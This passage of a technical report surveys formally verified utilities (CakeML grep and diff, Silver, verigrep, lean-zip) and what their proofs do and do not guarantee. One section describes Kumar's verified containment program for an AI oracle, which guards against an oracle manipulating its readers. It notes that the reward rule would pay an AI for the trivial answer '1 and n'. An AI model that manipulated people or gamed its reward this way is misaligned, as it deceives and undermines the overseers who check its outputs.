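- The function is correct if the next limit is not zero.
- If the next limit is zero and the function is correct for the rest of the list, then it is correct for the whole list.

If the list starts 0, 0, 5, the function is correct from the 5 onwards, therefore from the zero before it, and therefore from the beginning. This argument works for any finite number of zeros, and the assumption guarantees that the number before the next useful limit is finite. The assumption sets no maximum for that number, so the theorem doesn't limit how long grep may take to print a line.

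This assumption means that the file system never blocks a write forever, and Férée and colleagues consider it weak. People who use the library don't have to think about the list. The specification of `print` states only that some suitable list exists, because tracking the exact list through a program would require counting all its reads and writes, and that count depends on the limits.

### From source code to machine code

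The compiler is also a function in HOL4, about 15,000 lines long. It translates a program through a dozen or so intermediate languages, each somewhat closer to machine code. Early steps remove modules and simplify pattern matching, later ones choose processor instructions and assign values to registers, and the last encodes the result as bytes. The compiler can produce code for five processor families, including the x86-64 chips common in desktop computers.

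The compiler's correctness theorem covers all source programs. If the stated conditions hold, such as the machine starting in a suitable state, the compiled program behaves as the source program does. Kumar and colleagues give the proof's length as more than 100,000 lines. The translator has no general correctness theorem, so each function it translates needs a new proof.

Behaviour here includes calls to the outside world. All the intermediate languages use the same interface for these calls, and the definition of CakeML includes a record of each call and the bytes passed in and out. This is why a theorem about what grep prints can still hold after compilation, even though the compiler changes nearly everything else about the program.

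The general theorem doesn't specify which bytes the compiler produces for grep. To prove what they are, the CakeML developers have HOL4 evaluate the compiler on grep's source code, using only HOL4's rules of inference. This produces a theorem that the compiler's output for grep is a particular sequence of bytes. A developer could also get the bytes by running the compiler as an ordinary program, but would then have to trust that run.

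Evaluation in the logic is slow. Kumar and colleagues report times from 15 minutes to two days. In one CakeML build log, compiling the project's examples took nearly six hours, and the proofs that followed took less than seven minutes.

### How the theorems join

The chain for grep has these parts:

| Part | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Matcher proof | The matcher accepts exactly the strings in L(r). |
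| Translation | The CakeML matcher computes the same results as the HOL4 function. |
| Program logic | The wrapper, given a correct CakeML matcher, produces the specified output. |
| Compiler theorem | The machine code for any program behaves as its source code does. |
| Evaluation in HOL4 | A particular sequence of bytes is the compiler's output for this program. |

The theorem about the wrapper assumes that the wrapper receives CakeML code for some HOL4 function, and the translator's theorem provides this for Slind's matcher. The matcher proof then justifies replacing "lines that the matcher accepts" with "lines in L(r)". Because the program logic is sound, the result describes how the source program runs, and the compiler theorem extends it to the program's machine code. The theorem from evaluation identifies the bytes of that machine code.

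HOL4 also checks these connections, so a mismatch would prevent the final theorem from being proved. For instance, the theorems could not be combined if the wrapper's proof and the definition of its calls used different definitions of a file. CakeML's official tutorial follows the same order for a small word-counting program. One file contains the program and the proof about its source code, another compiles the program in HOL4, and a third constructs the final theorem.

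### The grep theorem in plain words

Suppose that a user gives grep a pattern and one or more file names. The theorem about its source code is that the program terminates with the following output:

- If the pattern is not valid, grep prints an error message and searches nothing.
- For each file that exists, it prints every line that the pattern describes, with the file's name and a colon in front, and no other lines.
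- For each file that doesn't exist, it prints an error message.

If the user leaves out the pattern or the file names, grep prints a short message on how to use it. Error messages go to a separate stream, so they don't mix with the matching lines.

The theorem assumes that a file descriptor is free, since grep could not open a file without one, and that the computation of derivatives terminates for the given pattern. Slind's matcher needs the second premise, unlike the algorithm in the previous section, because it prepares a table of all the derivatives in advance so that it can process each character of a line with a quick look-up. It finishes the table when it finds no new derivatives, which happens only if its simplifications make enough equivalent expressions identical. Férée and colleagues call a general proof of termination for this kind of derivation an open problem. For an individual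 pattern, completing the table proves that the computation terminates.

The specification also uses the program's own parser to interpret patterns. If the parser mistakenly treated `|` as `*`, the specification would too, and the theorem would still hold. To know what the theorem guarantees for a particular pattern, a reader therefore has to read the parser as well as the definition of L(r).

### From the 2017 preview to the published version

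An early grep came out before the whole chain was complete. In *Bootstrapped compiler preview*, a March 2017 thread on the CakeML developers' mailing list, Kumar (2017) offered the other developers a compiled version to try. It supported sequence, choice and repetition, the dot for any character, `\d` for a digit, and simple character sets such as `[abcd]`. Sets could not contain ranges such as `[a-d]`, complements or escaped characters. Kumar added in a second message that ordinary characters stood for themselves, with an escape where necessary.

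He said the program was "pretty slow" compared with GNU grep, though he gave no measurements, and that it had fewer features. He had a theorem about the source code but had not yet produced the one about the machine code.

This version also matched the pattern against whole lines, so to find a match anywhere in a line, a user had to type `.*` on both sides of the pattern. Slind, who had written the formalization of regular expressions, tried the program and could not get a match. After Kumar explained the rule, Slind (2017), in *Bootstrapped compiler preview*, replied that he had left out the surrounding `.*`. The program met its specification, but the specification differed from what an experienced user expected of grep. Kumar suggested that a later version might add the `.*` automatically.

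In 2017, the file library could only read files. By the time Férée and colleagues published their paper in 2018, it could also write them, and its model included partial reads and writes. The main function in the paper still passes the parsed pattern straight to the function that builds the matcher, with no visible step that adds `.*`, so it seems the pattern still had to match the whole line.

The missing machine-code theorem also appears to exist now. Férée and colleagues list grep among their verified programs and state in their conclusion that the applications are verified down to the machine code that runs on the processor. But their appendix on grep gives only the theorem about its source code, so the evidence for the machine-code step is this general statement. They released the code and proofs for all their examples with version 2.1 of CakeML. CakeML's official repository was still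 under active development in March 2025 and contained verified example programs, the translator, the program logic and the compiler.

### Diff and patch

Férée and colleagues describe the method in most detail for `diff`, which lists the line-by-line differences between two files, and `patch`, which applies such a list to a file. `diff` first finds a longest common subsequence, a longest list of lines that occurs in both files in the same order, possibly with other lines in between. It then reports the remaining lines of the first file as deletions and those of the second as additions.

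For example, suppose one file has the lines a, b, c and the other has b, a, c. One longest common subsequence is b, c, so diff can turn the first file into the second by deleting the a at the beginning and adding an a after the b. Another is a, c, which would give a different but equally short list of changes.

Férée and colleagues began with a simple algorithm for this problem that takes exponential time. They then verified one that takes quadratic time, and finally an improved version that takes linear time in the best case. All three are functions in HOL4, so the proofs about them don't involve files or memory.

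The specification comes from the description of diff in the POSIX standard. Férée and colleagues turned each of its three sentences into a theorem:

- **The output is a list of changes that converts one file into the other.** If patch applies the output of diff to the first file, the result is the second file.
- **The list should be minimal.** If the files have m and n lines and their longest common subsequence has k, then diff reports exactly m + n − 2k changed lines. In the example this is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.
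- **Identical files produce no output.** If both files have the same lines, the output is empty.

The theorem about conversion would also allow a diff that deleted every line of the first file and added every line of the second. The minimality theorem rules this out, but it only concerns the number of lines, so a program could satisfy it by reporting the right number of wrong lines. The theorem about identical files is not redundant either, because diff's output also contains lines that give the position of each change, which the minimality theorem doesn't count.

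Even together, the three theorems don't fully determine the output format. Conversion would still hold if diff and patch both used the same alternative notation for positions. GNU's diff, however, would not always satisfy the minimality theorem, because it uses shortcuts when a minimal list would take too long to compute.

To make a complete program, Férée and colleagues translated the algorithm into CakeML and wrote a wrapper that reads the two files and prints the result. They proved that diff prints what the HOL4 function returns for the lines of the two files, or a suitable error message if a file is missing or the number of arguments is wrong. Like the grep theorem, this one assumes that a file descriptor is free. Because the CakeML compiler is verified, the result also holds for the machine code it produces.

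The paper gives the size of each part of this work, measured in lines of definitions and proofs:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Longest common subsequences | 1,098 |
| Diff and patch algorithms | 1,270 |
| Translation and wrapper | 200 |

Fifty-nine of the last 200 lines prove the input-output behaviour of diff. Férée and colleagues describe these as fairly routine, and none deals with the internals of the file system. More than nine tenths of the total went into the algorithms. The paper has no such figures for grep, whose matcher came from Slind's earlier work. The diff figures exclude the file library, the program logic and the compiler, which developers can reuse for other CakeML programs without proving them again.

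## Which other small programs have been verified, and how completely?

A proof about a program can stop at any of several layers. The highest is the algorithm, written in a notation that no computer runs. Below it are the source code, the source code together with its input and output, the machine code, and finally the design of the processor. A proof that reaches a lower layer leaves less to take on trust, but the theorem isn't necessarily stronger. A proof about machine code could establish that the output is right or merely that the program terminates.

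### Two more greps

*Certified Bit-Coded Regular Expression Parsing* (Ribeiro and Du Bois, 2017) presents verigrep, a search tool with a matcher verified in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant. In Agda, a function's type can state what the function must achieve, and Agda accepts the function only if its code contains a proof that it does so.

The search function in verigrep takes a line and a pattern, and returns either a matching part of the line with a proof that it matches, or a proof that no part matches. It starts at the first character and takes derivatives of the pattern until the remaining pattern accepts the empty string. If that never happens, it starts again from the second character, and so on. The theorem therefore covers matches anywhere in a line, whereas users of the early CakeML grep had to type `.*` around their patterns.

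The function as published stops at the shortest match from its starting position. That is enough for printing whole lines, but POSIX requires the longest match. Ribeiro and Du Bois left proofs about the POSIX rule to future work.

The matcher also records how a text matched, as a sequence of bits. For a choice, 0 means the left alternative and 1 the right. For a repetition, 0 starts another copy and 1 ends the series. The match of `(a|b)*` with "ab" has the code 00011: another copy, left, another copy, right, end. Ribeiro and Du Bois proved that decoding such a sequence recovers the original record of the match.

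One printed rule contradicts their theorems. It gives the derivative of `ε` as `ε` instead of `∅`, which would make the pattern `a` match "aa". This is presumably a misprint, since Agda could not have accepted the correctness proof for that rule. The theorems apply to the source files that Agda checked, not to the code printed in the paper.

The proofs cover only the matcher. Ribeiro and Du Bois wrote the pattern parser with an ordinary library that calls Haskell functions, and they report no theorem about the parser or about reading files. They compared verigrep's speed with that of GNU grep, Google's RE2 and a Haskell library, using the pattern `(a|b|ab)*` on files with thousands of repetitions of "a" or "ab". Verigrep was slower than all of them. They had not found the cause, but the algorithm printed in their paper never simplifies its derivatives, and the same omission made Sulzmann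 and Lu's algorithm run out of memory in Ausaf and Urban's test.

Sol Swords of the University of Texas wrote another grep, with a copyright date of 2004, for the theorem prover ACL2. ACL2's logic is part of the programming language Common Lisp, so a function in a theorem is also code that a Lisp system can run. As Férée and colleagues point out, this avoids printing the function in another language, but users still have to trust the Lisp compiler.

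Swords proved some properties of the matcher and none of the program around it. The matcher, in Debian's *regex-exec.lisp*, supports capture groups and back-references. According to a comment, it returns the longest match from the earliest position, but the theorems about it concern more basic properties:

- **Termination.** Each recursive call reduces a measure that compares first the size of the pattern, then the amount of text left, then the number of repetitions still required.
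- **Valid positions.** When a back-reference matches, the matcher continues from a position inside the string and never moves backwards.
- **Well-formed records.** Storing the text of a capture group produces a list in the format that the other functions expect.

None of these properties involves a definition of which strings match, so, like the theorems of Lean 4 Regex, they don't guarantee correct answers.

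The code that interprets options, reads files and prints results is in Debian's *grep-command-line.lisp*. Near the top, a command switches ACL2 to "program mode", in which it runs functions without proving anything about them, even that they terminate. The file has a visible bug in its handling of `-q`. That option should make grep print nothing, and Swords listed it next to the silent mode, but the code selects the mode for `-o`, which prints the matching text.

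### Proofs that found bugs in existing programs

Researchers wrote the greps described so far with a theorem prover in mind. `Get_Line`, which reads a line of text and is part of the standard library of the language Ada, was in use long before anyone tried to verify it. Férée and colleagues report that verifying `Get_Line` in SPARK, a version of Ada with an automated verifier, uncovered several long-standing bugs.

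`Get_Line` relies on the C function `fgets`, which reads up to a given number of characters from a file. A caller has to handle lines longer than this limit, lines that exactly reach it, and a last line with no line break. In the proof, ghost variables, which exist only for verification, hold the file's contents and the current reading position. A contract for `fgets` describes how each call changes them. The proof assumes this contract, just as the proof of CakeML's grep assumes its model of `write`.

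A proof about an algorithm alone can also help find bugs in real software. Gian Ntzik and Philippa Gardner studied `rm -r`, the Unix command that deletes a directory and everything in it. Although their proof was about an algorithm in a small language of loops and file operations, Férée and colleagues report that Ntzik and Gardner exposed bugs in several known implementations. If the algorithm is wrong, every program that follows it faithfully is wrong too. But the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular `rm` is correct, because a programmer can still make mistakes when turning the algorithm into code.

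Directories make `rm -r` harder to reason about than grep. The path `a/b/../c` enters directory b and leaves it again before reaching c. If a program deletes b, this path stops working even though c still exists. Ntzik and Gardner's logic covers paths and directories, while the CakeML model represents the whole file system as a single directory.

### Down to machine code

CakeML's `cat`, which prints files one after another, and `sort`, which prints lines in order, have the same kind of proof as its grep. The specification of `sort` is that the output is an ordered permutation of the input lines. If the program compares whole lines, only one output meets this specification, because two lines can tie only if they are identical.

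Férée and colleagues list other components that must be trusted for these theorems, besides HOL4 and the functions that access files: a small program that writes the compiled bytes to a file, the linker that produces the executable, the operating system's loader and the model of the processor. Their model of files also assumes that no other program changes the files, permissions never prevent access, every file is finite, and standard output is separate from all files. The command `cat log >> log` violates the last assumption because it appends the program's output to the file it is reading. A simple `cat` could keep reading its own output until the disk was full, and the theorem that `cat` terminates doesn't cover this case.

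Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, used the same tools for a small program that would stand between an AI system and its users. The AI system is an "oracle", which only answers questions. If it were rewarded for answers that people read, it might choose answers to influence those people. Stuart Armstrong's scheme therefore rewards it only for answers that nobody sees.

In Kumar's example, the question is a number n, the product of two primes, and the answer should be its factors. The program receives a random byte, a number from 0 to 255. If the byte is below 128, the program prints the answer and gives no reward. Otherwise it erases the answer and gives a reward of 1 if the two factors multiply to n. Kumar obtained a theorem about the program's x86 machine code. The theorem doesn't establish that the byte is random, so the even chance of erasure depends on the outside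 source that supplies the byte.

The specification fits on one slide, so a reader can also check what it leaves out. It tests only whether the two numbers multiply to n, so it would reward an AI system that always answered "1 and n" without factoring anything.

### CakeML programs on a verified processor

A theorem about machine code still depends on the processor and operating system working correctly. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) removed much of this dependence by building a simple processor called Silver and running CakeML programs on it without an operating system. They described the processor as a function in HOL4. A tool then translated the function into Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits, and produced a proof that the two behave alike. Another proof shows that the circuit carries out Silver's instructions correctly.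 For any number of instructions, the circuit reaches the state those instructions should produce after some number of clock cycles. The number of cycles can differ from the number of instructions because the circuit sometimes has to wait for memory. Lööw and colleagues also wrote the system calls in Silver machine code and verified them, so programs could read input and print without unverified system code on Silver itself.

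They combined these results with the compiler's theorem. For `wc`, a program that counts words, the final theorem begins with these assumptions:

- The input is no larger than about 5 MB.
- The memory starts with the right contents.
- The memory and the other devices behave as modelled.

Under these assumptions, the processor eventually halts and stays halted, and the output is the correct word count unless the program runs out of memory. If it runs out, the program may print only the beginning of the answer, such as "1" instead of "12", but its exit code will be nonzero.

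Lööw and colleagues ran `wc`, `sort`, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler itself on the Silver processor, which they implemented on an FPGA, a chip that a user can configure as a circuit. They do not mention running grep. Silver gives programs only the command line and the standard streams, so a grep that opens files by name presumably could not search them. Silver is also slow. Sorting a 1,000-line file took a few seconds, and compiling a one-line program took around four hours, compared with two to three seconds on a modern Intel processor.

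Several parts of the system were trusted without proof. These include the step that prints the circuit as Verilog text and the commercial tool that turns Verilog into a chip configuration. The formal model of Verilog also has to agree with that tool, and the FPGA and memory have to work. In the laboratory, a Python script on a second processor running Linux loaded the memory and handled the printed output, and some unverified Verilog connected Silver to the rest of the board. Lööw and colleagues chose this set-up for convenience and think they could remove the second processor with little effort.

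Replacing assumptions with proofs also exposed an error in earlier work. Some of the assumptions that the CakeML compiler's main theorem made about the alignment of memory addresses contradicted each other. No real machine could satisfy them all, so the theorem was true but useless. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it until Lööw and colleagues tried to prove that Silver met the assumptions.

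Lööw and colleagues found another problem by running programs, which at first failed their start-up checks because the memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong. The compiler's theorem allowed this because it counted such a failure as running out of memory. The researchers then changed the checks to fall back on a valid default.

Earlier projects had also tried to verify a whole computer system. The CLI stack, from the late 1980s and early 1990s, had a verified processor and two verified compilers, but J Strother Moore, one of its main architects, called the compilers' languages "too simple to be of practical use". The Verisoft project in the 2000s had a more advanced processor than Silver, but it relied on an unverified tool to translate the design into Verilog. Lööw and colleagues say their system was the first of this kind to run a realistic compiler and have a single theorem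 covering it from the program down to the hardware.

### Comparing the proofs

The table orders the programs by the lowest layer each proof reaches. Every entry also depends on its specification and on the tool or person that checked the proof.

| Program | Tool | Property proved | Lowest verified layer | What is trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r` | Ntzik and Gardner's program logic | Correct recursive deletion | Algorithm | Any actual implementation |
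| ACL2 grep | ACL2 | Matcher terminates; positions and records are valid | Source code of the matcher | Which strings match, all other code, Lisp compiler |
| verigrep | Agda | Finds a match exactly when one exists | Source code of the matcher | Pattern parser, file handling, compilers |
| lean-regex | Lean | Finds a match exactly when one exists; groups are right | Source code of the matcher | Pattern parser, Lean compiler |
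| lean-zip (data compression) | Lean | Decompression restores the compressed data | Source code | Lean compiler and runtime |
| `Get_Line` | SPARK | Reads a line correctly | Source code with input and output | Contract for `fgets`, solvers, Ada compiler |
| `cat`, `sort`, `grep`, `diff` | HOL4 and CakeML | Output is the specified one | Machine code | Operating system, linker, processor |
| Kumar's oracle program | HOL4 and CakeML | Follows the reward rule | Machine code | Source of random bytes, loading of the code, processor |
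| `wc`, `sort`, CakeML compiler | HOL4, CakeML and Silver | Output is the specified one, unless memory runs out | Processor design in Verilog | Circuit tools, chip, memory, laboratory set-up |

The matchers of verigrep and the ACL2 grep are at the same layer, but only verigrep's theorem guarantees correct answers. A user who wants to know whether grep will miss a line would learn more from that theorem than from a proof that the ACL2 matcher's machine code always terminates.

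### What made these proofs feasible

Most of these programs have a short specification. For `wc`, it is essentially one expression for the number of pieces left after splitting the input at white space. Even the compiler's specification on Silver is short, because it refers to the compiler function in HOL4, which already had its own correctness proof. The compiler's final theorem has almost the same form as the one for `wc`, although the compiler is a far larger program.

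The programs also do one thing at a time, and the models assume that nothing else changes their files. This is why the proof about grep's main loop could use induction on the number of unread lines. If another program could add lines during the search, that number might never reach zero. Kumar lists concurrency, where several activities run at once, among the aspects of a system that are hard to specify or verify.

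A program that interacts little with the outside world needs only a small model of it. CakeML's standard library needs only nine system calls, which read and write data, open and close files, fetch the command line and exit. But Lööw and colleagues found that connecting the compiled programs to verified system code still took much more work than they had expected.

Three-way diff is also sequential and needs few system calls, but it has no short specification that people agree on. It combines two edited copies of the same file, for example when two programmers have changed it independently. Sanjeev Khanna and colleagues tried to specify it, assuming that ordinary two-way diff is correct. According to Férée and colleagues' summary, they found that three-way diff has few, if any, of the properties one might expect.

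A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original file has the lines a, b, c. One person swaps the first two lines, giving b, a, c, and another deletes b, giving a, c. A two-way diff can describe the swap in two equally short ways:

- **It adds b above a and deletes the old b.** Both people have now deleted the old b, so a merge can accept that change and add the new b. The result is b, a, c, and the second person's deletion has disappeared without a warning.
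- **It deletes a and adds it again below b.** These changes overlap with the deletion of b, so the merge reports a conflict.

Both descriptions satisfy all three theorems that Férée and colleagues proved about diff. The result of the merge therefore depends on which description diff produces, and a correct two-way diff could produce either. A programmer could use one merging algorithm as the specification and prove that a faster program always gives the same result. But if the algorithm silently discarded a deletion, the verified program would do so too.

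## What can still go wrong in a verified program?

A valid proof rules out any behaviour that contradicts the theorem, provided that its assumptions hold. Verified programs still fail, for four kinds of reason:

- The specification omits something that users want, such as matches anywhere in a line in the case of the early CakeML grep.
- An assumption about the program's surroundings is false. For example, another program may change a file during a search.
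- A part that the proof takes on trust has a defect.
- Nobody proved the property that matters. A program with correct output may be too slow, use too much memory or reveal a secret through its timing.

CakeML's grep illustrates all of these, though mostly as risks. A compression library called lean-zip supplies actual bugs.

### What grep's specification leaves out

Férée and colleagues write that their diff isn't a drop-in replacement for GNU's because it lacks the many command-line options. Their grep also takes only a pattern and some file names, and its theorem covers only the text it prints. The GNU manual describes a program that differs in many ways:

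| Behaviour | CakeML's grep | GNU grep |
|---|---|---|
| What the pattern must fit | Apparently the whole line | Any part of the line, or the whole line with `-x` |
| No file name given | Prints a usage message | Searches standard input |
| File name before each line | Always | By default, only when searching several files |
| Exit status | Not in the theorem | 0 if it selected a line, 1 if it didn't, normally 2 after an error |
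| A character | One byte | One or more bytes, depending on the language settings |
| Matching lines in binary files | Prints them | By default, usually prints only a notice that the file matches |

The exit status matters because scripts often run grep only to check whether a matching line exists. Replacing GNU grep with the verified program could break such a script even though every theorem is true.

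Character encodings cause a similar problem. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, "é" takes two bytes. With suitable language settings, GNU grep treats those bytes as one character, so the pattern `caf.` matches the whole word "café". A program that treats each byte as a character needs `caf..` to match the whole word. The CakeML theorem still holds, because in its model a file is a list of one-byte characters.

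CakeML's specification requires grep to print every matching line, whatever bytes it contains, which users may not want for binary files. GNU warns that printing binary data can have "nasty side effects" if the terminal interprets some of it as commands. GNU grep therefore stops printing lines from a file after it finds a null byte, and suppresses lines with encoding errors. A grep with this safeguard would violate CakeML's specification.

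A specification of GNU grep would have to settle questions that the manual leaves open. For instance, GNU doesn't specify whether the old letter "ſ" (long s) matches "s" with `-i`. A theorem would have to either allow both results or choose one, and GNU could change what grep does in the next version.

### When the assumptions about files are false

Ordinary use can break several of the assumptions that Férée and colleagues state for their file-system model:

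| Assumption | How it can fail | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| No other program changes the files | A server adds lines to a log during the search | The output fits neither the old contents nor the new |
| Permissions never prevent access | The user isn't allowed to read a file | Grep prints no matching lines from it |
| Every file is finite | The input comes from a program that never stops | The search never ends |
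| There are no directories | The user gives the name of a directory | The theorem doesn't determine the result |
| Writing eventually makes progress | The disk stays full | Grep never finishes printing |

If an assumption is false, the theorem no longer guarantees that the program will work, although it still may. The user must then rely on tests and careful programming, as with GNU grep. Férée and colleagues expect the model to grow. To cover permissions, for example, they would add permissions to the model's list of file contents and then prove the library's functions again.

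### The parts of grep that users must trust

CakeML's grep has the same trusted computing base as its `cat` and `sort`: HOL4, the tools that write, link and load the machine code, the operating system's file functions, and the models of files and the processor. The proof covers the compiler and the runtime system, which manages memory while a program runs, so neither is part of the base.

It does include the short C functions that connect grep to the operating system, which readers have to check by eye. In the paper by Férée and colleagues, the function for writing contains the line `assert(clen = 8)`, which is meant to stop the program unless the file descriptor is eight bytes long. In C, a single equals sign assigns a value and a double one compares, so this check sets `clen` to 8 and always passes. The function also stores the eight-byte descriptor in an `int`, which has only four bytes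 on most computers. Neither mistake should affect grep, because its verified library always sends eight bytes and operating systems use small numbers for open files. The released code may also differ from the printed version. Still, both mistakes are in a function of about ten lines that its authors wanted readers to inspect.

Proof assistants have bugs too. The most serious kind lets a user prove a contradiction, and from that any other statement, including that a broken matcher is correct. The public issue tracker for Agda, the proof assistant used for verigrep, listed 74 closed and 9 open reports of such bugs at one recent count. A programmer is unlikely to exploit one by accident while proving a matcher correct, but an automated search for proofs might find one.

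### Running out of memory

The theorem about grep's source code does not account for memory limits, but the compiler's theorem must, because a real machine can run out of memory. Lööw and colleagues' theorem for `wc` on the Silver processor allows the compiled program to stop when this happens, after printing only part of the correct output. Grep uses the same compiler, so it may also stop early and leave out matching lines, though it will not print a wrong line in that case.

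Even a short pattern can cause this. Slind's matcher builds a table of all the derivatives before it searches. The pattern `.*a` followed by thirty dots matches every line whose 31st character from the end is an a. While reading a line, the matcher has to keep track of which of the last 31 characters were a's, since any of them could turn out to be 31st from the end. The table needs an entry for each of the 2^31 possibilities, which is more than two billion.

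The table is finite, so the calculation terminates in the mathematical sense the theorem requires. But on an ordinary computer, grep would probably run out of memory before reading the first line. It would then print no matches, and a script that checked only the output would proceed as if there were none.

### A compression library written and proved by AI

Lean-zip is a Lean implementation of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. De Moura says it came from an experiment by Kim Morrison, a research software engineer at his organization. Morrison had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, convert zlib to Lean with little human guidance and no special theorem-proving tools.

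Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core. This version passed zlib's existing test suite. Claude then stated the main properties as theorems and proved them. The last step, writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one, was still in progress when de Moura published his account.

De Moura refers to "an AI agent". Other accounts credit ten agents with lean-zip, but in his March 2026 slides, *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura reports that ten agents built a different project, a small verified programming language, in a weekend.

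With the names shortened, lean-zip's main theorem is:

`decompress (compress data level) = ok data`

The theorem holds for every compression level and every byte sequence shorter than one gigabyte (1,073,741,824 bytes). The result `ok data` means decompression succeeds and returns the original data. Claude also proved theorems of this form for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, another format built on DEFLATE.

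The size limit comes from how Claude constructed the proof. Lean has to check that a function terminates. One way to ensure this is to give the function a counter, called fuel, that goes down at each step. If the fuel runs out, the function fails, so the proof has to show that there is always enough. Claude made this possible by limiting the size of the input. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit.

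De Moura described the result more broadly than the theorem did. A slide in his 30 March talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), reads "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." By June, slides from Lean showed a version that replaced the fixed limit with a maximum output size chosen by the user. The theorem for that version holds for all data up to the chosen size.

### What a round trip leaves open

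The round-trip theorem alone doesn't establish that lean-zip uses the zlib format, or even that it compresses anything. A pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. So would a compressor and decompressor that shared the same mistake. For example, the header of each DEFLATE block includes a two-bit code for the block's type. If both functions swapped the codes for two types, every round trip would succeed, but no other program could read the files.

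The theorem also doesn't cover data that lean-zip didn't compress. A user who downloads a file made by another program needs to know that lean-zip will decompress it correctly, or reject it safely if it is damaged or malicious.

Other theorems narrow this gap. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents that probably comes from the lean-zip project, describes proofs about a separate decoder that works on lists of bits. For each compression method, one theorem shows that the compressor's output consists of exactly the bits that carry the content, followed by fewer than eight bits of padding to fill the last byte. Another shows that extra bits after the content don't change what the decoder reads. The decoder needs this property because formats like zlib and gzip put more data after the compressed part, and it has to stop in the right place.

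If the bit-level decoder follows the DEFLATE standard, these theorems connect lean-zip to the real format. This is harder to establish, because the standard is an English document. If the decoder had the wrong type codes, the compressor could use the same wrong codes and the two would still match. The evidence against such a mistake comes from zlib's test suite, which lean-zip passed, and from a reader's comparison of the decoder with the standard. De Moura writes that the tests confirmed "behavioral equivalence", but they could confirm this only for the inputs in the suite.

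The English text isn't complete either. In *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*, Nayuki describes writing a decompressor from the standard alone and collecting the cases it leaves unspecified. Anyone who turns the standard into a formal specification has to decide how to handle those cases, and another implementer may decide differently.

At least one program had such a round-trip proof before lean-zip. Senjak (2018) formalized the DEFLATE standard in Coq, tested the formalization, and proved that his compression algorithm is the inverse of decompression, which he believed nobody had done before. By testing the formalization, he treated the specification as something that needs its own tests.

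### A hundred million attempts to break lean-zip

The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes a large fuzzing experiment on lean-zip, which tested the program with very many automatically generated inputs. Kirancodes had a Claude agent do the work, but first removed all theorems and documentation from the code so that the agent wouldn't learn that the program was verified and give up early. Kirancodes also removed the optional connection to the original C library, since bugs in that library would not be bugs in the Lean code.

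The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They targeted the library's code for compression and for unpacking ZIP, gzip, raw DEFLATE, tar and compressed tar files. The agent began with 359 sample files and wrote 48 more by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. It also built versions of the program that detect forbidden memory accesses, which might otherwise go unnoticed.

In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program. Kirancodes traced the crashes to two bugs, one in lean-zip and one in Lean. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

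The bug in lean-zip was in the code that reads ZIP archives, and lean-zip had no theorems about that code. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number. A 156-byte archive could give a size of several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes, which made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the number with the real size of the archive.

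The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime needs n + 24 bytes of memory, because each array has a 24-byte header. It calculates this sum as a 64-bit number, and a result of 2^64 or more starts again from zero. With the largest possible n:

`24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which becomes 23`

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes, and the function for reading files then copied up to n bytes into them. This is a buffer overflow, in which a program overwrites memory that belongs to something else. Attackers can sometimes use one to take control of a program. Again, a 156-byte ZIP archive was enough to trigger it. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when kirancodes published the post.

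A size check in the archive reader would have prevented both failures for ZIP files. But the runtime bug would have remained, and kirancodes could reproduce it with a five-line Lean program unrelated to compression. CakeML's trusted base doesn't include a runtime like this, because the compiler's proof covers the code that manages memory.

### How much credit the proofs deserve

Neither bug contradicts the round-trip theorem, and the runtime is separate from the kernel that checks proofs, although the post's title suggests that Lean had accepted a false theorem. This distinction doesn't help someone whose computer crashes on a malicious archive. A program depends on code beyond its verified functions, and de Moura's slogan about "every possible input" could easily lead a user to expect more than the proofs cover.

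The round-trip theorem can't explain all of the verified code's clean record, because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and fuzzers mostly feed a decompressor damaged or invented data. Lean's language rules prevent many memory errors even in programs without correctness proofs. The Claude agent, which didn't know about the theorems, credited Lean's type system and its checks that functions terminate.

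The unverified archive reader, which was written in the same language, supports this explanation. It crashed, but the only memory error it led to was in the C++ runtime. A fairer test of the proofs would compare lean-zip with an unverified Lean version of zlib and check for wrong output as well as crashes and memory errors.

The documentation for *lean-zip*, by kim-em, lists two weaknesses that are hard to find by fuzzing single files. First, while lean-zip unpacks an archive, another user of the computer could replace a directory with a link to a different place, and the program would write its files there. This violates the assumption, also made by CakeML's file model, that no other program interferes. Second, lean-zip has no built-in limit on total output when it decompresses data in small pieces. A small malicious file can expand enormously, so programs that accept files from strangers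 have to keep track of the total themselves.

### Earlier tests of verified systems

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, a 2011 paper by Xuejun Yang and colleagues, provides the comparison that the lean-zip experiment lacks. It describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program calculates a checksum from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler had produced wrong code. Csmith avoids operations whose result the C standard leaves open, because correct compilers may treat them differently.

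Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One was CompCert, most of which is proved correct in Coq. As kirancodes notes, its unverified front end, which reads the source program, had bugs, but its verified optimization passes had none. After CompCert's developers fixed these bugs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code.

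Another CompCert bug came from its model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model set no limit, so the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The proof was valid for the processor in the model. The assembler, the unverified program that turns instructions into bytes, rejected the bad code, so the mistake didn't lead to a faulty program.

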